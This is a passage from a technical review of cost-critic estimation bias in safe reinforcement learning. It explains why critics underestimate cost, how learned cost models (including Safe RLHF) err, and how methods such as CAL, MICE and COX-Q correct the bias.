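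For a state s, the *estimation bias* is

$$\text{bias}(s) = \hat{V}_c(s) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,c_t^{(i)},$$

where V̂_c(s) is the predicted cost from s, N is the number of episodes, T is the number of steps left in each, and c_t^(i) is the cost at step t of episode i. A negative bias means that the critic underestimates. In the invented run it was 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8.

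The end of the episode can distort the measured bias. Suppose the policy incurs a cost of 0.025 per step, γ is 0.99 and episodes stop after 1,000 steps. A critic that ignores the time limit predicts 2.5 everywhere. The discounted cost measured from the first step is also about 2.5, because costs beyond step 1,000 would have almost no weight. But from step 950, only 50 steps remain and the measured cost is about 1.0, so the measured bias is +1.5. This effect always makes the critic's predictions look too high, so it can hide real underestimation. Testing only states with at least 500 steps left avoids most of it, since costs after the cutoff would carry less than 1% of the weight.

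The number of episodes determines how small a bias the test can detect. If the discounted cost has a standard deviation of 3 between episodes, its average has a standard error of 0.3 over 100 episodes and about 0.1 over 1,000. A measured bias of −0.3 could easily be due to chance with 100 episodes, but probably not with 1,000.

Measuring a critic's error takes far more episodes when costs are rare. Suppose a collision has a cost of 10 and happens in one episode out of 200, so the true average cost per episode is 0.05 before discounting. A test with 100 episodes has a 61% chance of seeing no collisions, in which case a perfect critic would appear to overestimate. Even with 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.02, nearly half the true average.

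Accurate tests also need a lot of simulation. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps each take a million steps and give a single point on the curve. Ten such points would take as many steps as a ten-million-step training run.

The choice of states matters as much as the number of episodes, because errors in opposite directions cancel:

| States | True cost | Predicted cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
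| Safe | 1 | 6 | +5 |
| Risky | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Average, half of each | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

This critic is wrong in every state, and it estimates the difference in cost between safe and risky states as 9 instead of 19, but its average bias is zero. If 80% of the tested states were safe, the average bias would be +3 and the critic would look too cautious. Researchers should therefore report the bias separately for safe and risky states. The average absolute error, which is 5 here, also reveals the problem, though noise in the measured costs keeps it above zero even for a perfect critic.

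Testing a cost critic only at starting states shows whether it accurately predicts the cost of whole episodes. This gives little information about its accuracy in states next to a hazard, where the actor most needs good predictions. To test the critic there, researchers need a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, or enough episodes that pass through similar states.

### Why the estimates tend to be too low

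Suppose an agent can choose between two actions that each truly cost 10. The critic's estimate for each action is 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chance and independently of the other. Both estimates are right on average. But an agent that wants to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate, and that estimate is 12 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8. The expected minimum is

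$$0.25 \times 12 + 0.75 \times 8 = 9,$$

which is 1 below the true cost of either action. In general, if each estimate has an error ε_a that averages zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_a \bigl(Q_c(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\bigr)\Bigr] \le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

The size of the bias depends on the choice the agent faces. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8, so the bias is close to −2. If one of two actions truly costs 10 and the other 20, errors of 2 never change the choice, and there is no bias. There is also no bias if the errors for the two actions are always the same.

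An actor shifts gradually towards actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c rather than comparing every action and taking the minimum, so underestimation should be weaker than in the example. It should vanish when λ is zero, because the actor then ignores cost estimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt an earlier result on reward critics to argue that even a small actor update causes underestimation. The argument assumes that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of the policy that a correct critic would have produced.

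Bootstrapping, in which the critic learns from its own predictions for the next state, then makes a small bias large. If choosing the lower estimate introduces an error of −0.01 at every step, and nothing corrects it, the errors add up to

$$-0.01 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = -0.99.$$

That is 40% of a converted limit of 2.5.

Reward critics overestimate for the same reason. If the two actions each have a true reward of 10 and the same errors, and the agent picks the one with the higher estimate, that estimate averages 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11. A constrained agent can therefore overestimate an action's reward and underestimate its cost at the same time, and both errors make it more likely to take risks.

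Wu and colleagues argue that underestimation is worse in off-policy methods because their critics must evaluate actions that are uncommon in the replay buffer, which makes the errors larger. An agent that keeps interacting with the environment gets some correction. If it takes an action because the critic underestimates its cost, it incurs the cost and the critic can learn from it. An agent that trains on a fixed dataset never gets this feedback. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use the same argument about minimization to justify a deliberately pessimistic cost estimate in that setting.

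Cost estimates can also be too low because the critic has not learned enough yet. A new network typically predicts values near zero, and costs are never negative, so its early estimates are too low in dangerous states. The critic takes longer to correct this when costs are rare. Wu and colleagues saw a sign of this on Point Button, where a version of their critic designed to overestimate cost did not do so early in training. They attribute this to the task's sparse costs.

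### Two diagnostic experiments

Wu and colleagues ran the rollout test on the off-policy method SAC-Lagrangian in two tasks. They estimated the true cost by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted totals. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

This result fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the bias caused the violations. A more dangerous policy has a higher true cost, so a critic that is always 20% too low has a larger absolute error on that policy. The violations could therefore also be increasing the measured bias. Changing only the critic is a better test of cause, and Wu and colleagues found fewer violations when they made the estimate more pessimistic.

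Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy methods, CPO and PID-Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes for each estimate of the true cost. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated the cost during training across several environments. This is more surprising because on-policy critics learn from fresh data and should have less trouble with unfamiliar actions.

Choosing the lower estimate doesn't explain the underestimation very well. Gao and colleagues derive the bias from a learning rule that takes a minimum over actions, but the critics in their experiments predict the cost of a state and learn from the costs of the current policy's own episodes, so their training target contains no minimum. Noise can still have some effect, because each update moves the policy towards actions whose estimated cost was low partly by chance. The critic's predictions may then be too low for the states that the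 new policy visits.

The critic could also underestimate costs because it learns slowly from a starting value near zero, especially early in training. Lag behind the policy is unlikely to produce a consistently negative bias on its own, because a lagging critic would underestimate the cost while it is rising but overestimate it while it is falling. Gao and colleagues normalize costs during training, so the test is valid only if the predicted and measured costs are on the same scale.

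For critics that predict the cost of individual actions, an experiment could separate these explanations by measuring the critic's error on two actions in each state, the one the policy prefers and a random one. If selection causes the bias, the critic should underestimate the cost of the preferred action more than that of the random one. If the critic is just slow to learn, both estimates should be too low.

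### Ranking actions and meeting a limit

Guo and colleagues agree with Wu and colleagues that reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, while errors in the level of cost estimates can make a policy unsafe.

The claim about reward does not fully hold for a constrained agent. The agent weighs reward against cost, so the size of a difference in reward matters as well as its sign. In the first section's example with λ = 0.5, the actor preferred action A (reward 10, cost 4) to action B (reward 8, cost 1). If the reward critic instead estimates rewards of 9 and 8, it still ranks A first, but the scores become 7 and 7.5 and the actor switches to B. If the critic shrinks all differences in reward by the same factor, a smaller λ can compensate, but λ cannot correct an error that varies from state to state.

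When the cost critic also controls the multiplier λ, a uniform error in the critic shifts the cost at which the policy settles. λ stops changing when the *predicted* cost equals the limit. With a converted limit of 2.5 and a constant bias of −0.5, this happens at a true discounted cost of 3.0. If costs are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the policy settles at an episodic cost of about 30 instead of 25, as if the limit were 20% higher.

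The same error is more serious when the limit is low. A limit of 5 converts to about 0.5, so a bias of −0.5 lets the true cost settle at 1.0, twice the limit. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports that inaccurate critics lead to poor results for Lagrangian methods at low cost limits, possibly for this reason.

### Two routes from critic error to unsafe behaviour

Errors in a cost critic can affect training in two places. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual off-policy arrangement, in which one loss trains the actor and another trains the multiplier λ. The actor's loss contains λQ_c, so errors in the critic Q_c change which actions the policy learns to take. If the multiplier's loss also uses the critic, errors also change λ, which sets the weight on cost in the actor's loss.

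The first route does harm when errors differ between actions. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard has a true cost of 6 and a detour has a true cost of 3, but the critic estimates 2 for the shortcut and 3 for the detour. The shortcut also earns more reward, so the actor favors it at every value of λ. Measured costs would correctly raise λ, but until the critic learns from the collisions, a higher λ only makes the actor favor the shortcut more strongly, because the shortcut has the lower estimated cost.

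The second route does harm even if the critic's error is the same for every action, as in the calculation above. Updating λ with measured episode costs removes this route but not the first.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, trained agents on six Safety Gym tasks from camera images. The agent compressed the images into a learned description of the environment, which the critics took as input. Earlier off-policy work had updated the Lagrange multiplier λ using the cost critic's average prediction over states in the replay buffer. When Hogewind and colleagues tried this, the critic's bias prevented the agent from learning safe policies, and standard techniques for reducing the bias didn't solve the problem. They blame the camera's limited view, off-policy learning and one-step training targets.

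They then updated λ from the undiscounted cost of each training episode, while the actor kept using the critic. The resulting method, Safe SLAC, learned a safe policy on nearly all the tasks. On Doggo Goal, the average cost stayed slightly above the limit until they tripled the learning rate of λ, which also reduced the return.

This suggests that the second route caused most of the problem in these tasks, because the critic was evidently good enough to guide the actor. However, the comparison changes several things at once. The replay buffer contains states from older policies, while the training episodes come from the current one, and the new update also replaces discounted cost with undiscounted cost. Hogewind and colleagues describe the failure but don't measure the bias, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing critic error.

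A method without a multiplier can have the same problem. In the method of Guo and colleagues, the estimated cost determines the training objective. The agent trains only on reward when the estimate is well below the limit, only on cost when it is well above, and on both in between. An estimate that is too low keeps the agent training on reward when it should be reducing cost. The agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it has no new episodes whose measured cost could replace the estimate.

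### When the cost signal is itself learned

So far the environment has supplied the true cost at each step. In many real tasks nobody can write down a cost function, so researchers train a *cost model* on human judgements and then train the critic on the model's output. The total error then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\hat{V}_c - V_c}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{\hat{V}_c - V_{\hat{c}}}_{\text{critic}} + \underbrace{V_{\hat{c}} - V_c}_{\text{cost model}}.$$

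Here V_c is the true discounted cost, V_ĉ is the discounted cost according to the cost model, and V̂_c is the critic's prediction. Researchers can measure both parts of the error from one set of episodes if they record the true and modelled cost of every step. If the critic predicts 1.8, the modelled cost averages 2.6 and the true cost averages 2.2, the critic's error is −0.8 and the cost model's is +0.4. These errors partly cancel, so the total of −0.4 understates the critic's error.

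*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) measures the cost model's error separately. Its agents learn partly from imagined experience, so they need a network that predicts the cost of each imagined step. The paper compares these predictions with the costs that the robots incurred during the first million interactions on tasks with a speed limit. On two Ant tasks, the cost was zero until about 400,000 interactions, and the network neither predicted costs too early nor missed their onset. The error was about 0.05 per window of 14 imagined steps. If the errors were all in the same direction, they would add up to about 3.6 over 1,000 steps, which is not negligible when the limit is 25.

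That test uses the same batches that train the network, so it may understate the error in new situations. It also excludes rare, irreversible costs, such as losing a unit in the paper's combat tasks. The average error for those costs can be low even if the model misses every such event, so researchers also need to know what share of the real events the model detects.

#### Feedback on segments and comparisons

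The direction of the cost model's error depends on how people give feedback. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) study a method called RLSF in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. In this method, an evaluator labels a segment of an episode as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Every state in the segment gets the same label, and the cost model learns to classify states as safe or unsafe.

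A truly unsafe state is always labeled correctly, because any segment that contains it is unsafe, but a safe state can get the wrong label if an unsafe state appears in the same segment. Suppose a safe position beside a hazard appears 100 times in the feedback, and in 70 of those cases the robot enters the hazard later in the same segment. The position then has more unsafe labels than safe ones, so the model assigns it a cost of 1.

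Chirra and colleagues prove that this bias is never negative if the model fits the labels optimally and the feedback covers every state. Any policy that meets the limit under such a cost model therefore also meets it under the true cost. The bias equals the discounted number of visits to safe states that the model classifies as unsafe, and it is guaranteed to be zero only if each segment contains a single state.

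The guarantee doesn't cover the critic's errors. If the model overstates the cost by 0.4 and the critic understates the modelled cost by 0.8, the critic's estimate is 0.4 below the true cost, so the agent can still exceed the true limit. A neural network also won't fit the labels perfectly.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. On Point Circle, where evaluators labelled whole episodes, the learned cost was slightly too high. On Point Goal, where they labelled every state, it closely matched the true cost once there was enough data. The evaluator in both cases was a script with access to the true cost, so the results don't include the mistakes people would make. On Car Goal, RLSF's cost was 41.3, slightly over the limit of 40. The best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs reached 41.7, so policy training is a more likely cause of the excess than the cost model.

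Comparisons between episodes can produce the opposite bias. People say which of two episodes is safer, and a *Bradley-Terry model* learns costs that make those choices likely. Often people also label each episode as safe or unsafe. These judgments mainly teach the model the order of the costs and which side of the limit each one is on. Suppose three episodes have true costs of 0, 10 and 100, with a limit of 20. The average is 36.7, so the policy is unsafe. A model that assigns −2, −1 and 1, with a limit of 0, gets the order and the labels right. But the policy now appears safe, with an average of −0.67, because the learned costs don't reflect how bad the third episode was.

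Li, Ruan and Geng compared both kinds of feedback on navigation tasks. The table gives the true cost of the final policies, averaged over five seeds:

| Task and limit | Trained on true cost | Trained on comparisons | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

Training on true costs ended close to the limit, so most of the large deviations in the other two columns probably come from the cost models. Policies trained with the comparison model were too dangerous, and those trained with RLSF were too cautious. RLSF's return on Goal was 5.8, compared with 23.5 for training on true costs. Li, Ruan and Geng attribute this caution to how segments are labelled. Results from Chirra and colleagues support that explanation. With feedback on every state, RLSF had a cost of 35.1 on Point Goal at a limit of 40, and its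 return of 24.7 was close to the 26.2 of the best run with known costs.

#### Language models

Constrained training of language models has the same difficulty, where a model's answer takes the place of an episode. Safe RLHF, a widely used method, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harmfulness, then limits the average cost that the cost model predicts.

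*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples in which this cost model's scores are too high. The model assigns costs of 0.80 and 0.70 to two answers that the paper labels safe, which puts both in the unsafe range. The paper's own model gives them 0.05 and 0.35. The paper attributes this to Safe RLHF having to rank one of two harmless answers as more harmful. That explains why the two scores differ, but not why they are in the unsafe range, since two different scores could both be in the safe range. The examples are also selected and come from a paper that proposes a competing method, so they show that the error exists but not how common it is.

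Evaluations often measure cost with the same kind of model that may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses its own trained models to plot each answer's reward and cost, and counts an answer as harmful if the modelled cost is above zero. Such a plot can show whether training satisfied the modelled constraint, but it leaves out any type of harm that the cost model fails to detect.

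In a small test with a one-billion-parameter language model, Li, Ruan and Geng used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate judge. Their method and Safe RLHF had almost the same modelled cost, −3.03 and −2.97, but the judge gave their method a higher win rate for harmlessness, 82.1% compared with 76.5%. The judge is also a language model and makes errors, so the gap doesn't establish which method is safer. Measuring the cost model's error would require reliable human labels for the trained model's answers, because training favours answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

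## Corrections to cost critics and whether they make agents safer

When a cost critic tends to predict too little cost, most corrections raise its predictions selectively, in states where the critic is likely to be wrong or where an error would be dangerous. They are selective because raising every prediction by the same amount would work much like lowering the cost limit.

### An upper bound from several critics

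CAL, short for conservative augmented Lagrangian, trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the critics should come to agree. Where data are scarce they can still differ, so Wu and colleagues treat their spread as a measure of uncertainty and add a multiple of it to their average:

$$\hat{Q}_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}_c(s,a) + k\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\Bigl(\hat{Q}_c^{i}(s,a)-\bar{Q}_c(s,a)\Bigr)^2}.$$

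Here E is the number of critics (four on velocity tasks and six on navigation tasks), Q̄_c is their average and k sets the size of the margin. UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*.

The table shows three invented states, each with four critics and a limit of 12.

| Four estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound at k = 0.5 | Bound at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12, 14 | 11 | 2.24 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
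| 10.5, 11, 11, 11.5 | 11 | 0.35 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first state, the mean is under the limit, but adding half a standard deviation puts the estimate over it. The second state has the same mean, but the critics' estimates barely differ, so it counts as safe even at k = 2.

The third state shows how the method can fail. If the true cost is 13, all four critics are badly wrong, but they agree, so the bound adds nothing. This can easily happen early in training, when all the critics still predict low costs, and it probably happened on Point Button.

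CAL uses the bound both to train the actor and to update the multiplier λ, the two steps through which a critic's error can make a policy unsafe. It still trains each critic on that critic's own predictions rather than on the bound, so the margin does not build up through bootstrapping.

When Wu and colleagues added the bound to SAC-Lagrangian with k = 2, the cost estimates moved from far below the true cost to above it, and the policies kept to the limit better. However, the agent earned less return because it avoided some safe policies.

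To recover some of that return, CAL adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian method. In effect, the actor's weight on cost becomes

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(\hat{Q}_c^{\text{UCB}} - d)\bigr),$$

with the bound averaged over states and actions. With λ = 5, ρ = 10 and a limit of 2.5, an estimate of 2.7 raises the weight to 7 and an estimate of 2.3 lowers it to 3. Wu and colleagues argue that this keeps the policy in one region, where it collects enough data for the critics to agree, so that the margin shrinks. In two example tasks, the spread did fall towards zero and the bound approached the true cost. CAL therefore starts with deliberate overestimation, at least where its critics disagree, and ends up close to calibrated.

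The most informative ablation set k to zero, which kept the ensemble and the quadratic penalty but removed the margin. Violations became much more common, and on Point Button and Car Button the policy never settled within the limit. Larger values of k generally lowered the cost, but very large ones also limited the return. Adding more critics usually lowered the cost too, but the effect was small except on the harder of the two Car Button levels.

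Other ablations show that the critic is only part of the explanation. Removing the quadratic penalty while keeping the same formula for the bound caused severe oscillations and more violations. CAL with k = 0.5 also had fewer violations during training than the bound alone with a much larger k.

CAL usually updates its networks 20 times per step in the environment, far more often than most of the methods it was compared with, so it may have been safer simply because it trained more. Wu and colleagues checked this on two tasks by running the other off-policy methods with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates improved these methods' returns but did not help them satisfy the constraints.

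CAL was also tested outside the simulator, on an advertising platform where the policy bids on behalf of advertisers. The reward is what the advertisers pay, and the constraint is each advertiser's target return on that spending. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL's violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and advertisers paid more than twice as much under CAL as under the next best method. These results are encouraging, but 17.3% is hardly safe. The trial also compared whole methods, so it can't show how much the critic contributed.

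### Extra cost near remembered danger

Gao and colleagues raise cost estimates near states where the agent has already been unsafe. Their method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), stores states in which the policy from the previous iteration incurred a cost. It then compares each new state s with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory and computes an *intrinsic cost*:

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{m \in N(s)}\frac{\xi}{\lVert f(s)-f(m)\rVert^2+\xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001.$$

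N(s) is the set of neighbours, and f compresses a state into fewer numbers so that the search needs less computation. If all ten neighbours are 0.03 away, the intrinsic cost is 2.29. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. MICE normalizes these values before using them.

The critic's training target then becomes

$$c + \beta\,c^I + \gamma\,\hat{Q}_c(s',a'),$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The factor β depends on the critic's measured error ε, which is its estimate minus the discounted cost in recent episodes:

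$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\Bigl(0,\; \gamma^{n}\bigl(\beta_n - \alpha\,\varepsilon_n/c^I\bigr)\Bigr).$$

If β is 0.5, the step size α is 0.1 and the intrinsic cost is 1, the inner bracket is 0.58 for an error of −0.8 and 0.42 for an error of +0.8. An underestimate therefore strengthens the correction.

The factor γ^n gradually switches the correction off. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.90 after 10 updates and less than 0.01 after 500. Gao and colleagues need the correction to fade for their proof that the critic converges to the true cost, which also assumes a finite problem and a lookup table instead of a neural network. But the correction fades even if the bias remains.

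In the rollout test, MICE produced much higher estimates than the unmodified methods, and its bias approached zero during training. Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, which takes the higher of two critics' estimates, on Point Goal and Car Goal. It reduced the underestimation without removing it, while MICE's bias was closer to zero, and MICE kept to the limit better and earned more reward. Gao and colleagues think the two critics remain too similar to fully correct each other's errors.

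These bias curves are a less independent test than they appear, because MICE adjusts β using the same kind of error that the curves measure. Low bias is also easier to achieve with a safe policy, because its true cost is small. Dividing the bias by the true cost would help show whether low bias comes from an accurate critic or a safe policy, although the ratio is undefined when the true cost is zero.

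The main tests of MICE covered four navigation and four velocity tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and six seeds. MICE exceeded the limit less than the baselines did, with similar or higher returns. On the velocity tasks, both MICE and Sauté stayed within the limit throughout training, but MICE earned more reward. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

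It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting the critic, because the intrinsic cost makes the constraint stricter as well. Gao and colleagues prove that the next policy's cost is at most

$$d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where I is the discounted total of the added cost βc^I, φ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ϵ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. An added cost of just 0.005 per step gives I = 0.5 at γ = 0.99. With a converted limit of 2.5, that is like lowering the episodic limit from 25 to 20. An agent with a perfect critic would also become safer if its limit dropped by a fifth.

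The bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. With the paper's φ of 0.01 and a small ϵ of 0.01, its last term is about 14, more than five times the converted limit.

Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the intrinsic cost with a fixed amount of 3, 5 or 15. All three amounts lowered the policy's performance, and adding 5 produced more violations than adding 3. They conclude that a larger addition to the cost estimate doesn't necessarily make the agent safer, and that MICE's benefit doesn't come only from making the agent more cautious in general.

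The first conclusion is reasonable and may have a simple explanation. MICE's constraint, like CPO's, uses the cost advantage c + γV(s′) − V(s). If every value V is too high by 5, the advantage falls by 5 × (1 − γ), or 0.05 at γ = 0.99. The constraint then multiplies the advantage by 1/(1 − γ), so the policy's estimated cost is 5 units too low. If the constants raised every value this way, they loosened the constraint, and 5 loosened it more than 3. With only six seeds, the difference could also be due to chance.

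The second conclusion needs a closer comparison, because MICE differs from a fixed cost both in where it adds cost and in adjusting the amount. Testing MICE with its memory but a fixed β would separate these two effects.

### Pooled quantile critics

Each of COX-Q's critics predicts a set of quantiles of the future cost, such as the 10% and 20% quantiles, instead of a single average. Li and colleagues pool the quantiles of five cost critics, sort them and can drop the lowest before using the rest as the training target.

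For example, one critic might predict the quantiles 0, 1, 2 and 5, and another 0, 2, 4 and 10. The average of all eight is 3.0. Dropping the two lowest, both zeros, raises the average to 4.0. The critics are trained to match the shortened list, so the increase builds up from one prediction to the next, and even a small cut can have a large effect.

Li and colleagues dropped cost quantiles only on the velocity tasks. They kept all the quantiles for navigation because rewards and costs are sparse there and dropping too many can slow learning. They also kept them all in their driving experiment. On the navigation tasks, the actor and the multiplier λ instead used an upper bound based on the worst half of the predicted costs. In the example above, the worst half is 2, 4, 5 and 10, which averages 5.25. This bound can therefore be more pessimistic than truncation, but its pessimism doesn't build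 up in the same way because the critics still learn from all the quantiles.

The navigation results cover five tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and ten seeds per method. COX-Q's return was similar to or higher than those of the other off-policy methods, and clearly higher on Point Push and both levels of Car Button. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit. Its estimation bias approached zero on every task, while the other methods were either too cautious or unstable. Li and colleagues ran CAL, one of these other methods, with one update per step instead of 20 because more updates made it too cautious on tasks where each step costs either 0 or 1.

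COX-Q still underestimated costs early in training, and it exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests during that period. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, more than exploration, is the main obstacle on tasks with sparse costs. In an ablation, removing COX-Q's exploration rule or replacing it with ORAC's made little difference on the navigation tasks. The rule was evidently not what made COX-Q better there, which supports the conclusion about exploration. The ablation doesn't establish that underestimation caused the early violations, because every version used the same critics.

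A drawback of pooling is that the critics may agree even about actions that are rare in the data, because they all learn from the same mixture of quantiles. Their spread would then be a poor measure of uncertainty, as in the third state in CAL's table. Li and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their method.

None of these corrections easily fixes early underestimation, because they all depend on costs the agent has already incurred. Disagreement between CAL's critics isn't a useful warning of a danger that is missing from their training data, and MICE's memory is empty until the agent has been unsafe. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from an existing dataset when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect. Li and colleagues suggest replaying the most informative past steps more often, so that the critic learns more from the few costs it has.

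### Upper bounds for fixed datasets

The case for overestimating costs is stronger when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't correct its estimates by trial.

DRCORL, the method of Guo and colleagues, uses the same upper bound as CAL, with four critics and k = 2. The bound is 15.5 for the estimates 8, 10, 12 and 14. DRCORL uses it to choose the training objective. It also adds a term to the critic loss that pushes up the predicted cost of the policy's own actions, so both the bound and the critic training raise the cost estimate.

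*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead trains the critic so that the average predicted cost of unsafe actions, and of actions unlike those in the dataset, is at least a chosen threshold. The estimates may then be far too high for some of these actions. The paper describes this as acceptable because the policy will avoid them anyway, which is sensible unless a better policy would use one of them.

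Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL on four velocity tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table compares it with CPQ, an earlier method that also estimates costs pessimistically. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst episode in the dataset and 1 is the best. A normalized cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | CPQ: return | CPQ: cost | DRCORL: return | DRCORL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
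| HalfCheetah | 0.71 | 14.70 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

DRCORL stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks. CPQ, which uses a pessimistic critic, did far worse on Ant than any episode in the dataset and learned almost nothing on Walker2d, yet its cost on HalfCheetah was nearly 15 times the limit. A pessimistic critic therefore does not guarantee that a policy will be useful or safe.

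DRCORL's results don't show that its upper bound made the agent safe. The method also keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, which on its own limits how far the agent can stray into unfamiliar actions. The ablations vary the cost limit and the strength of this restriction, but not the bound.

Pessimism can also be applied after training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that takes the highest cost estimate from four critics to judge whether an action is safe. Among its test tasks, prediction error was largest on HalfCheetah, where the agent also behaved more conservatively. A less accurate critic can make an agent more careful if its errors lean towards overestimating cost, which taking the maximum encourages.

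### When overestimation keeps an agent from learning

Further exploration tends to correct underestimates of cost but not overestimates, because the agent avoids an action that looks costly and never learns that it was safe.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ORAC, gives an example in a small maze. A short path to the goal usually has a low cost but occasionally has one far above the limit. A longer path has a fixed cost within the limit. When the high cost on the short path was rare enough, an agent that judged actions by their worst outcomes took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues infer from this behaviour that the agent avoided the long path because it overestimated that path's cost.

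ORAC reached the goal by the safe path. It explores using a low estimate of cost, the average of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of their spread, while still training the final policy to be cautious. The agent can then discover that a path is safer than it seemed, but exploring this way makes data collection more dangerous, as ORAC's driving results showed.

### Whether a less biased critic makes an agent safer

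Underestimated costs and violations may occur together only because costs are rare. Early in training, an agent has seen too few costs for its critic to predict them or its policy to avoid them. COX-Q might therefore have exceeded the limit at that stage even with a perfect critic.

CAL's test with k = 0 is better evidence because it changes only the safety margin. It shows that raising cost estimates can make an agent safer, but not that accurate estimates do. Cost generally kept falling as k rose, as expected from a growing safety margin.

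A simple calculation shows how the two can come apart. With a converted limit of 2.5, a constant bias of −0.5 made the policy in the previous section settle at an episodic cost of 30 instead of 25. Suppose that average costs per epoch vary around the settled level with a standard deviation of 4, following a normal distribution:

| Critic's bias | Average episodic cost | Epochs over the limit of 25 |
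|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30 | 89% |
| 0 | 25 | 50% |
| +0.5 | 20 | 11% |

Correcting a critic that underestimates cost makes the agent much safer, but even with a perfectly calibrated critic, the agent exceeds the limit half the time. The agent is safest here with a critic that overestimates cost by as much as the first one underestimated it. A team that wants few violations should therefore leave some margin below the limit, and calibration matters mainly because it lets the team choose the size of that margin.

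MICE's critic had less bias than the higher of two critics, and its policy was safer, but its cost estimates were also higher. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether accuracy or caution made the policy safer. Separating the two would require a comparison in which the more accurate critic has the lower estimates.

COX-Q's navigation results come closest to this. Some of the other methods were too cautious, while COX-Q had almost no bias, stayed within the limit by the end of training and earned at least as much reward. This suggests that accuracy mainly improves return once a method is already cautious. However, COX-Q combined an unbiased average with deliberate pessimism, because its actor and multiplier used the worst half of the predicted costs, so these results can't separate the effects of the two.

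Using CAL's upper bound only for the actor, or only for λ, would show whether the bound helps by steering the agent away from uncertain actions or just by keeping λ higher.

The second would compare the upper bound with an uncorrected critic that is given a lower limit. If the uncorrected critic has a constant bias of −0.5, lowering the converted limit from 2.5 to 1.5 brings the true cost to 2.0, which is also the true cost with a bias of +0.5 at the original limit. If the upper bound then earned more reward or had fewer very costly episodes at the same average cost, its benefit would come partly from where it adds caution, not only from how much it adds.

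## Calibration of predicted failure probabilities and cost distributions

A critic can predict the average cost perfectly without showing how likely rare disasters are, so some methods predict the probability of a failure or the whole distribution of future cost. Mean estimation bias alone is too weak a test of these predictions. They must also be *calibrated*, which means that events with a predicted probability of 5% happen about 5% of the time.

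### Testing a predicted probability

Suppose a critic assigns a 5% risk of failure to each of 100 states, and researchers run the policy once from each. If 12 runs fail, the observed failure rate is 7 percentage points above the prediction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 12 or more runs would fail only about 0.4% of the time if the true risk were 5%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 100 states came from only ten episodes, a single bad episode could account for most of the failures.

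A *reliability diagram* sorts all of a critic's predictions into bins and plots the observed failure rate in each bin against the average predicted risk. Perfect calibration gives points on the diagonal, and points above it mean that the critic underestimates risk.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use two standard summary numbers, the *expected calibration error* (ECE) and the *Brier score*:

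$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j}\frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_j-\bar{p}_j\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

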